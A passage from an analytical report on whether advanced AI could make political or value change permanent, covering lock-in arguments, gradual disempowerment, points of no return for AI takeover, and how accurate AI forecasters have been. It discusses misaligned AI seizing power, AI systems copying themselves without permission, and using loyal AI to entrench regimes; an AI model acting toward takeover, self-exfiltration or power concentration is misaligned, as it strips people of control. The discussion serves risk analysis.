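Claims that AI could make a change permanent usually start from history, and rely much less on METR's data than forecasts of AI's speed do. No government or ideology has ever kept control of a large part of the world permanently, because rulers die, subjects revolt, enemies invade and beliefs change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove those sources of change, so that a government or a set of values could last for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

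### What lock-in means

*Lock-in* is a state in which some feature of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues say it starts when only a few long-run outcomes for that feature remain likely. Before then, even an observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations couldn't predict how the feature would turn out in the long run. Human extinction meets this definition. A race between two countries to build advanced AI could also meet it if the result shaped everything that came later, even though the winner's government might change many times.

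The philosopher Toby Ord instead calls a feature locked in when it is almost impossible to change. The two definitions can give different results for a government of AI systems that could rewrite its constitution at any time but will never want to. Finnveden and colleagues would count the constitution as locked in. Under Ord's definition, the answer depends on whether anyone there is able to change it, which is unclear. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that their definition treats a dictator's hasty decree the same way as the view of a society that has debated a question for centuries and is still willing to change its mind.

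### What ended past regimes

Finnveden and colleagues went through the main reasons governments have fallen or changed course and asked whether each would still apply in a world with AGI.

| Source of change | Example | How advanced AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders age and die | New leaders changed the course of communist rule in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and spare copies survive accidents and assassinations |
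| Soldiers or officials turn against the government | Coups that the army launched or allowed | Loyal AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials |
| Foreign powers invade or set an example | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| New technology favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant government controls new technology, or nothing important remains to invent |

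Removing only one source of political change may do little to make a regime permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because something else would soon end their rule.

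### The arithmetic of persistence

If a regime has the same chance q of falling every year, then

chance of surviving t years = (1 − q)^t

| Chance of falling each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

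To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime needs a yearly risk of ending below about 0.7 in a million (ln 2 divided by a million). Natural disasters alone could exceed that. Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of permanently destroying civilisation, or about one in a million per year. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a civilisation of AI systems would be much harder to destroy. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

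The argument for permanence fails if even one ordinary cause of change remains. Small yearly risks from different causes roughly add up, so the largest remaining one determines how long a regime is likely to last. Suppose each of the four sources of change in the first table has a 0.25% chance of ending a regime in any year. If AI removes three of them completely, the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years rises from almost nothing to 8%, but its chance of lasting a million years is still practically zero.

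A long list of fallen regimes doesn't refute the argument that AI could make a government permanent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a government run by AI would fall at the old rate of 1% a year, and a 10% chance that it would never fall. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is just over 10%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that it never falls. A critic has to show that a permanent government is impossible or very unlikely.

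### Can an institution keep the same goals?

A government that wants to preserve its values first has to store them. Digital copies make this easy. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corrupting a given piece of data before the next check, at least two of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and at least three of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in different countries would also protect the data from a local disaster.

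Written text leaves too much open to interpretation to preserve an institution's values reliably. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the values in an AI system that has discussed thousands of difficult cases with the institution's founders. Officials could restart the original system whenever a new question arose. The philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

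The AI systems that run the institution must also keep following those values as they learn about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to an earlier, well-tested state, having less experienced copies supervise them, and letting many copies vote on important decisions. Voting works well against random errors but much less well against shared ones, because an argument that persuades one copy may persuade them all. To prevent this, the institution could keep its systems away from disturbing arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology, which might preserve its goals but would mean giving up an enormous amount.

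The plan also requires developers to give AI systems the intended goals, which they can't yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a government with no rivals could use slow and costly methods, and would need only human-level AI. They add that if nobody solves the problem, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. That would be a lasting loss for people, but particular values wouldn't necessarily persist, because the AI systems might not have stable goals either.

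Finally, the government would have to prevent rebellion. The most extreme method would be to assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably performed at least as many operations a second as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the output of the world economy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, which would take between eight and 26 years at past rates, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a government would need so much surveillance, since it could concentrate on weapons and on people trying to leave for space. They are less sure about cybersecurity, because one successful attack could do more damage in a highly centralised world.

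### What the argument does not claim

Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an institution is technically feasible. They don't claim that anyone is likely to build it, or that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They also accept that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders couldn't later change, and that people might eventually agree on similar values whatever happened first.

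They consider their arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain about loyalty and drift, because they can't rule out every way an AI system's goals might change. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid new problems by never changing. A society lasting trillions of years would have to travel through space and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think such a society is more likely than not to be possible.

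The argument about rebellion and foreign attack starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. How one government would gain that power is a separate question that depends partly on whether an intelligence explosion would give one country or company a decisive lead.

### MacAskill's wider case

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill responds to people who expect the effects of today's decisions to fade over thousands of years because civilisation has always kept changing. He compares civilisation to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. But the ball settles because friction slows the wheel, so the comparison supports his argument only if something would slow social change in a similar way.

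MacAskill suggests several things besides AI-run institutions that could make a change permanent. Rulers might live indefinitely. Governments or parents might choose the values of the next generation, most of whom would probably be AI systems. A religious zealot might alter their own mind so that no evidence could ever shake their faith. If solar systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to claim them could keep them forever.

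Some of these changes could happen without a dictator. If moral progress depends on young people rejecting some of their parents' beliefs, a democracy whose citizens chose their children's values could end that progress. A dictatorship might not need a secret police, because it could design citizens who approved of it.

A regime could also make itself secure in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is safe for ten years, uses that time to make itself safe for the next 20, and then for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in each period. If every period lasted ten years, it would have almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. But if each period is twice as long as the last, 17 periods cover 1.3 million years, and the government has a 17% chance of surviving them all. Keeping the risk at 10% as the periods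 double would require it to halve its yearly risk 16 times in a row.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the long-run future by about a third, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, a reduction of a third would be like learning that the chance of the better outcome was 79% or 21% rather than 50%. On this estimate, this century would matter a great deal but leave much undecided. The figure is MacAskill's personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

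He also disputes the common view that extinction is a special case because only its effects are sure to last. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space. On those figures, human extinction would leave our part of space empty at most a quarter of the time. Extinction would mainly change who lived there, so judging its long-run harm would require comparing civilisations, as it does for other kinds of lock-in.

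### Competition between societies

A government that had eliminated every internal threat could still face attack from outside. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in history, regards such outside threats as the main difficulty for lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he argues that technology could plausibly end ageing, disorder and natural disasters, but that there is no similar reason to expect it to end military competition. He gives three ways in which competition might end anyway.

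One route to lock-in is that the first developer of very advanced AI might gain such a lead that nobody could challenge it. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months could be worth several centuries of progress. For a three-month lead to be worth 200 years at today's pace, progress would have to become 800 times as fast. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic in October 2026 was a factor of about two, and the leading AI companies have so far stayed fairly close to one another. This route therefore depends on an extreme intelligence explosion.

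The major powers might instead divide up territory and promise never to attack. Countries have always found such promises hard to trust. MacAskill thinks AI could enforce them if each side could inspect the other's military systems and confirm that they would obey the treaty. That would require understanding how AI systems work much better than anyone does now.

Karnofsky's last possibility is that space settlements might be easy to defend. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers developed new weapons. MacAskill argues that a defensive advantage could last if it still existed once there was nothing important left to invent, though nobody can test this now.

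Competition might also continue but still lead to a predictable future. Robin Hanson, who criticised Karnofsky's account of lock-in on his blog Overcoming Bias, expects competition to fill the world with beings who must work almost all the time to survive. People wouldn't be free to choose a different outcome, even though no government had chosen this one. Karnofsky also allows that the future might stay open, perhaps because people deliberately keep it that way.

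Karnofsky calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says that most of his case for the importance of this century does not depend on it. If advanced AI soon replaced people as the main force in the world, this century would still be people's last chance to influence that transition, even if society kept changing unpredictably for billions of years afterwards.

### Would anyone choose permanence?

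Governments able to lock in their values might decide not to. Karnofsky answers that an open society could become closed at any time, whereas a closed one might never reopen. If an open society has a 5% chance of closing each century, it has a 36% chance of staying open for 2,000 years. But if closed societies also had a 5% chance of reopening each century, a society would be open half the time in the long run. Karnofsky's answer therefore works only if closed societies are much more stable than open ones.

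MacAskill notes that many rulers have tried to make their beliefs permanent. In the 13th century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such cases show that some people would want lock-in, but not that they would control the technology needed for it. The same technology could also protect freedom. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those its members approve of, such as democratic votes.

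### Losing influence without a takeover

Most of these arguments involve people or AI systems deliberately seizing or keeping power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described another possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), whose conference version is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep those people fairly content.

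AI could take over human roles one at a time. A company that replaces its managers with better and cheaper AI can take customers from rivals that don't. Governments face similar pressure if AI makes better decisions than officials, and people may come to prefer AI companions and entertainment. Each step might look sensible and be easy to reverse on its own. But once other organisations had taken the same step, one that reversed it alone would be at a disadvantage, much as a typist gains little by abandoning QWERTY while everyone else keeps it.

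Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment might not happen on a particular date or have leaders whom people can resist. It also wouldn't require any AI system to disobey its owner. Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to stop it even if they noticed it, because companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence both laws and public opinion.

When Wiblin interviewed David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, he objected that people who own the AI systems would receive the profits, so they needn't become poorer. But a person can gain income and still lose influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. If output rises twentyfold and workers' share falls to 5%, they earn 100 units, more than before. But if the government taxes all income at the same rate, workers' share of its revenue falls from 60% to 5%, so it has much less reason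 to care what they want. Profits from AI would help only if ownership was widespread and governments continued to protect it. Duvenaud replied that competition could still harm people even if everyone's AI system served its owner perfectly.

### Evidence for gradual disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and also permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. The paper describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low score at one time doesn't show that people have permanently lost the means to regain influence. For example, someone who lets an accountant do their taxes has little influence over the calculations but can still hire a different accountant.

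How people use AI today is only indirect evidence about whether a change could become permanent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for harmful patterns in real conversations with language models, such as people coming to believe false things or adopting judgements that don't reflect their own values. It distinguishes these patterns from following an AI system's advice, which may be harmless, and from the more lasting, society-wide loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems working alone.

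Losing direct control of AI systems isn't conclusive evidence of permanent change. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling the AI systems. Researchers could test the theory of gradual disempowerment by looking for results it predicts and results that would count against it.

| What to measure | Evidence for the theory | Evidence against it |
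|---|---|---|
| Companies that keep people in charge of decisions | They lose customers to companies that don't | They do as well as their rivals |
| Government policy | It follows voters' wishes less closely as governments depend less on their work | It follows voters' wishes as closely as before |
| Attempts to take decisions back from AI | They become more costly and more often fail | They succeed at a cost people accept |

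The last row matters most for permanence. The first two rows could show that people were losing influence, but only attempts to regain it can show how hard it would be to regain. Even if those attempts failed repeatedly, the cause might be temporary, such as a government that voters later remove.

Critics doubt that people would be so passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would limit it. For example, people who lose their jobs to AI might organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use it. Leaving out such responses would be like keeping x and dropping −x³ in the equation from the first section. Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, but they expect competition to overcome it. Neither side has measured whether resistance or competition is stronger.

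Jedlička doesn't think resistance makes the future safe. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. Similarly, a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money at once. Opposition to AI might therefore prevent a slow loss of influence but cause a sudden conflict.

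*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* roughly guesses that a disaster of this kind is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that giving decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that society could deal with problems as they arise. Defenders of the theory reply that society's ability to respond in time depends on whom the AI systems serve, since a system that serves a government or company may refuse to help citizens weaken it.

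### The point of no return

A disaster can become unavoidable long before it happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made this argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He said that people who want to prevent an AI takeover should plan around the *point of no return*, after which a given group can do little to prevent an outcome. For example, if AI systems will seize power in ten years but nobody will be able to stop them after year four, a six-year safety project will finish too late.

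Kokotajlo gives an example in which a company has safely contained a dangerous AI system, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rivals are about to build and release their own. In another, fairly weak AI earns so much money that its owners can block any attempt to slow it down. Persuasive AI could also make public debate so hostile that no government will take the danger seriously. AI systems don't yet control the world in any of these cases.

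Critics object that a point of no return depends partly on what the people involved are able to do. In the model with two resting states, for example, when the pressure a rises from 0.38 to 0.39, x begins a slow climb towards the upper state, and the time left to stop it depends on how far someone can lower a.

| How far the group can lower a | Latest time to act |
|---|---|
| To 0.38 | About 16.5 units after the rise |
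| To 0.20 | About 24 units after the rise |
| To −0.39 | Any time, even after x reaches the upper state |

Groups watching the same system can correctly disagree about whether it has passed the point of no return, because they have different options for changing it. For example, a small charity might already be unable to stop a dangerous AI project that a large government could still stop years later. Anyone who claims that AI has passed the point of no return should specify whose options they mean.

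The date also depends on how much influence counts as significant. Suppose a group could lower the risk of a catastrophe by ten percentage points today, and that this figure halves every two years. The point of no return comes in two years if significant means at least five points, and in about six and a half years if it means at least one. Kokotajlo acknowledged that influence might disappear gradually and might have started disappearing years ago. In that case, a curve showing how much influence a group still has over time would be more informative than a single date.

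If governments are still able to shut AI down but no longer willing to, they can become willing again, for example after an accident or a rise in unemployment. Some people would also call this situation a point of no return, but it is permanent only if governments lose the means to act first, or if something stops them from becoming willing again, such as AI companies gaining enough influence over elections and the news to keep their opponents out of power. If a government has a 20% chance each year of becoming willing to act, there is an 89% chance that it will become willing at least once in ten years. If it will lose the ability to act after three years, the chance that it becomes willing in time is 49%.

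## How accurate are the people who forecast such shifts?

People mostly rely on judgement when they estimate the chances of lock-in, an intelligence explosion or a point of no return, so it would help to know whose judgement is reliable. Researchers can measure this for weather forecasters, who make many similar predictions and soon learn the results. Large, lasting changes caused by AI have few or no precedents, and some would leave nobody to check the forecast.

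### Scoring a probability

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. For a single event, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. Their expected score is

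q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what they state, so they do best when p equals q.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event doesn't happen | Brier score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but it takes many outcomes to show who is accurate. Suppose one person gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance by 2035, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen. The first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by about 52 to 48. If 32 similar but independent events all failed to happen, the factor would be about 21, but nobody expects that many separate chances to test forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

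If one forecast gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, the event happening would favour the 10% forecast by a factor of ten. But if the event is human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. People can only record survival, which favours the lower forecast, however high the risk was.

A claim that a change is permanent can be disproved but never confirmed. For example, a forecast that a government will last for a million years fails if the government falls sooner, but no one alive today could see it succeed.

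### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, has tried to learn about long-term forecasts by asking the same people both long-term and short-term questions. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead the two groups to agree, but the groups still disagreed at the end.

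By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
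| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results mostly reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than expected. Each result alone favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and all four together probably don't favour them by much more. If the results were independent, the combined figure would be about 65 to 1.

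Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Forecasters underestimated some technologies, but they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median expert expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

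Individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This comparison is of limited use for judging forecasts of abrupt change, because average accuracy scores barely penalize a forecaster for ruling out a rare event. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who always gives it no chance gets an average Brier score of 0.0200, while someone who correctly says 2% gets 0.0196 (lower is better).

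### Forecasts for 2025

In a larger survey, 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
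| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted test scores fairly well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected public concern to rise much further than it did. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies' combined revenue rate was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The rate also grew almost fivefold over the next year, faster than most people had expected.

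Some well-known predictions instead overestimated AI. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also lists a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a short list of famous mathematical problems) in 2025. None did, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. People remember such predictions because they were bold, so a list of them can't show how often forecasters overestimate AI.

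Even forecasters with good records can quickly come to doubt their forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. By February she thought those about software engineering were "much too conservative" (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### Questions that could change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find out why forecasters disagree. It brought together 22 people with very different views of the danger from AI. The worried group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The groups worked together to find *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

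As an example of a crux, suppose someone whose forecast is 20% thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will copy itself without permission by 2030. If they would raise their forecast to 32% in that case, they should lower it to 16% otherwise, because 0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 16 = 20. Writing down both numbers in advance makes it harder to claim afterwards that either result confirmed what they already believed.

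Near-term questions couldn't settle most of this disagreement. The study found that one of the best questions would probably close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. To move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, evidence would have to be about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe was coming than if it wasn't.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions roughly every month. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters said 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform at least nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

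Asking whether a panel will agree gives a vague question a definite answer, but that answer depends on who is on the panel. In a pilot study with FRI on whether AI-driven research would triple the pace of progress, METR (2025) similarly defined progress by what a hypothetical panel of experts would conclude about the economic value of different models.

Readers can also compare forecasts over time while a question is still open. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, some median dates for general AI have moved later. Some delay is built into such forecasts, so a later date isn't necessarily an admission of error. If someone always gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, their median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later every year. A date that moves faster than that suggests the forecaster has seen evidence against early arrival.

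### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a similar median forecast when the team started writing. Lifland also said the team accepted that the details were unlikely in order to give specific hypotheses. A story with 20 independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of getting them all right, so it makes more sense to judge the scenario by how closely events have followed it.

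The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each prediction, it calculated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

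The 65% figure depends on how the team combined its results. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, the team averaged within each category before combining the categories. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A milestone that the scenario placed two years away would take 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and 29 months at 84%.

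The team's published graph of time horizons also had a drawing error. Actual growth was 66% of the pace shown on the graph but slightly ahead of a central run of the model behind it. The line that tdko's commenter had found far too steep was therefore partly the result of that error.

| Date in 2026 | What the *AI 2027* team reported |
|---|---|
| February | Progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
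| April | Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace |
| November | If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario |

The August grade is higher partly because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) dropped older predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025. The scenario's biggest numerical error was predicting much more growth in public attention to AI than occurred. The update also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted.

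The August update clarified that the team's forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption is a reasonable way to separate a technical forecast from a political one, but it makes the forecast harder to score. If governments or companies slow AI down and a milestone comes late, people could argue indefinitely about whether the forecast was wrong. The team could prevent this by saying in advance how much of a slowdown would void the forecast.

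The November result reversed the team's grade on the measure most relevant to an intelligence explosion. In February, its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research had scored only 17%, its worst result. Lifland explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. Suppose a scenario predicts that a speedup will rise from 1.3 to 1.5, and its authors later decide that it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The speedup grew by the predicted amount but only reached the level where the scenario began, so progress is either on schedule or at zero, depending on which comparison the authors use.

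METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gave this less than a 50% chance and worried that some people were overreacting.

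Accurate forecasters can make large revisions, but there is a limit to how much they should change their minds. If someone starts at 50% and their probabilities are well calibrated, the squares of all their later changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time they learn the answer. Three swings of 30 percentage points already add up to 0.27. One forecaster could easily exceed the average by chance, but a group that regularly did so would be overreacting to news. This test can begin to reveal a problem before the outcome is known.

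### The forecast that research would speed up only slightly

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2. Greenblatt's forecast fitted his view that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd reported that view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, along with the Anthropic staff's figure of 4. In Cotra's simple formula, if software provides half of all progress, making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes progress about 1.13 times as fast.

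Greenblatt had also written, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe in a fourfold productivity gain, which he thought very unlikely. By the same formula, researchers have to be about six times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. If METR is right, the gain at Anthropic is already more than fourfold.

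His forecast hasn't clearly failed, because METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3, the top of his range. Others also expected less than METR found. Cotra wrote that the result suggested much faster progress than most researchers outside the AI companies, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected.

### How views differ by workplace

People inside AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to believe in their own work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

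Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to such self-improvement through steady progress, while academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance.

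Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched the technology improve quickly while one objection after another proved wrong. Academics pointed out that AI had often fallen short of what was promised, and that companies had an incentive to exaggerate for investors. But academics also faced pressure over their opinions. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company, so working there may not be what convinced them.

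The interviews can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part, and found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion". One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants into categories. The researchers also gave participants an unclear definition. They described each generation of AI improving faster than the last but called the result exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time.

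METR's later finding at Anthropic that AI seems to be speeding up research gives some support to the company researchers, but it doesn't show that they were right about an explosion. Outsiders may also find that claim increasingly hard to check. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep AI in-house if it could greatly speed up research.

### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

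There is a reasonable case for trusting people who predicted recent AI progress well, because many arguments for abrupt change depend on how soon AI will be able to do certain kinds of work. People who repeatedly underestimated test scores may also be underestimating how quickly AI will gain those abilities. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts to all four AI results in the table. Anyone who accepted the superforecasters' views on AI because of their general forecasting record should now have less confidence in those views.

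However, the correlations FRI found between participants' accuracy on the questions it had scored and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. This is only weak evidence that short-term skill is useless. Even with all 169 participants included, a correlation would have a margin of error of about ±0.15. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real relation look weaker, and few of those questions were about AI.

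The 2025 survey points to a deeper difficulty. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests that two people can agree about test scores and still disagree about how much those scores tell us about the wider effects of AI. To see why this matters, consider a forecast of an abrupt and irreversible change:

chance of the change = chance of the capability × chance it causes an abrupt change × chance that change is irreversible

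where each chance assumes that the steps before it have happened.

| | Capability | Abrupt change | Irreversible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 40% | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| Sceptic | 40% | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |

Suppose both forecasters see surprisingly high test scores and raise the first number to 80%. Their overall forecasts double to 16% and 0.4%, but the worried forecaster's is still 40 times the sceptic's. Even perfectly accurate forecasts about tests wouldn't show which forecaster is right about the other two steps.

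Forecasters could build a more relevant record by predicting those steps on a smaller scale, such as how quickly companies reorganise after a new model appears and whether they can later reverse the changes. The poor forecasts of revenue and public concern in 2025 suggest that this is harder than predicting test scores. FRI's next questions include labour force participation in wealthy countries and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. FRI will score these questions in 2030, about three years after the *AI 2027* team now expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers.

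## How strong must a warning be to justify action?

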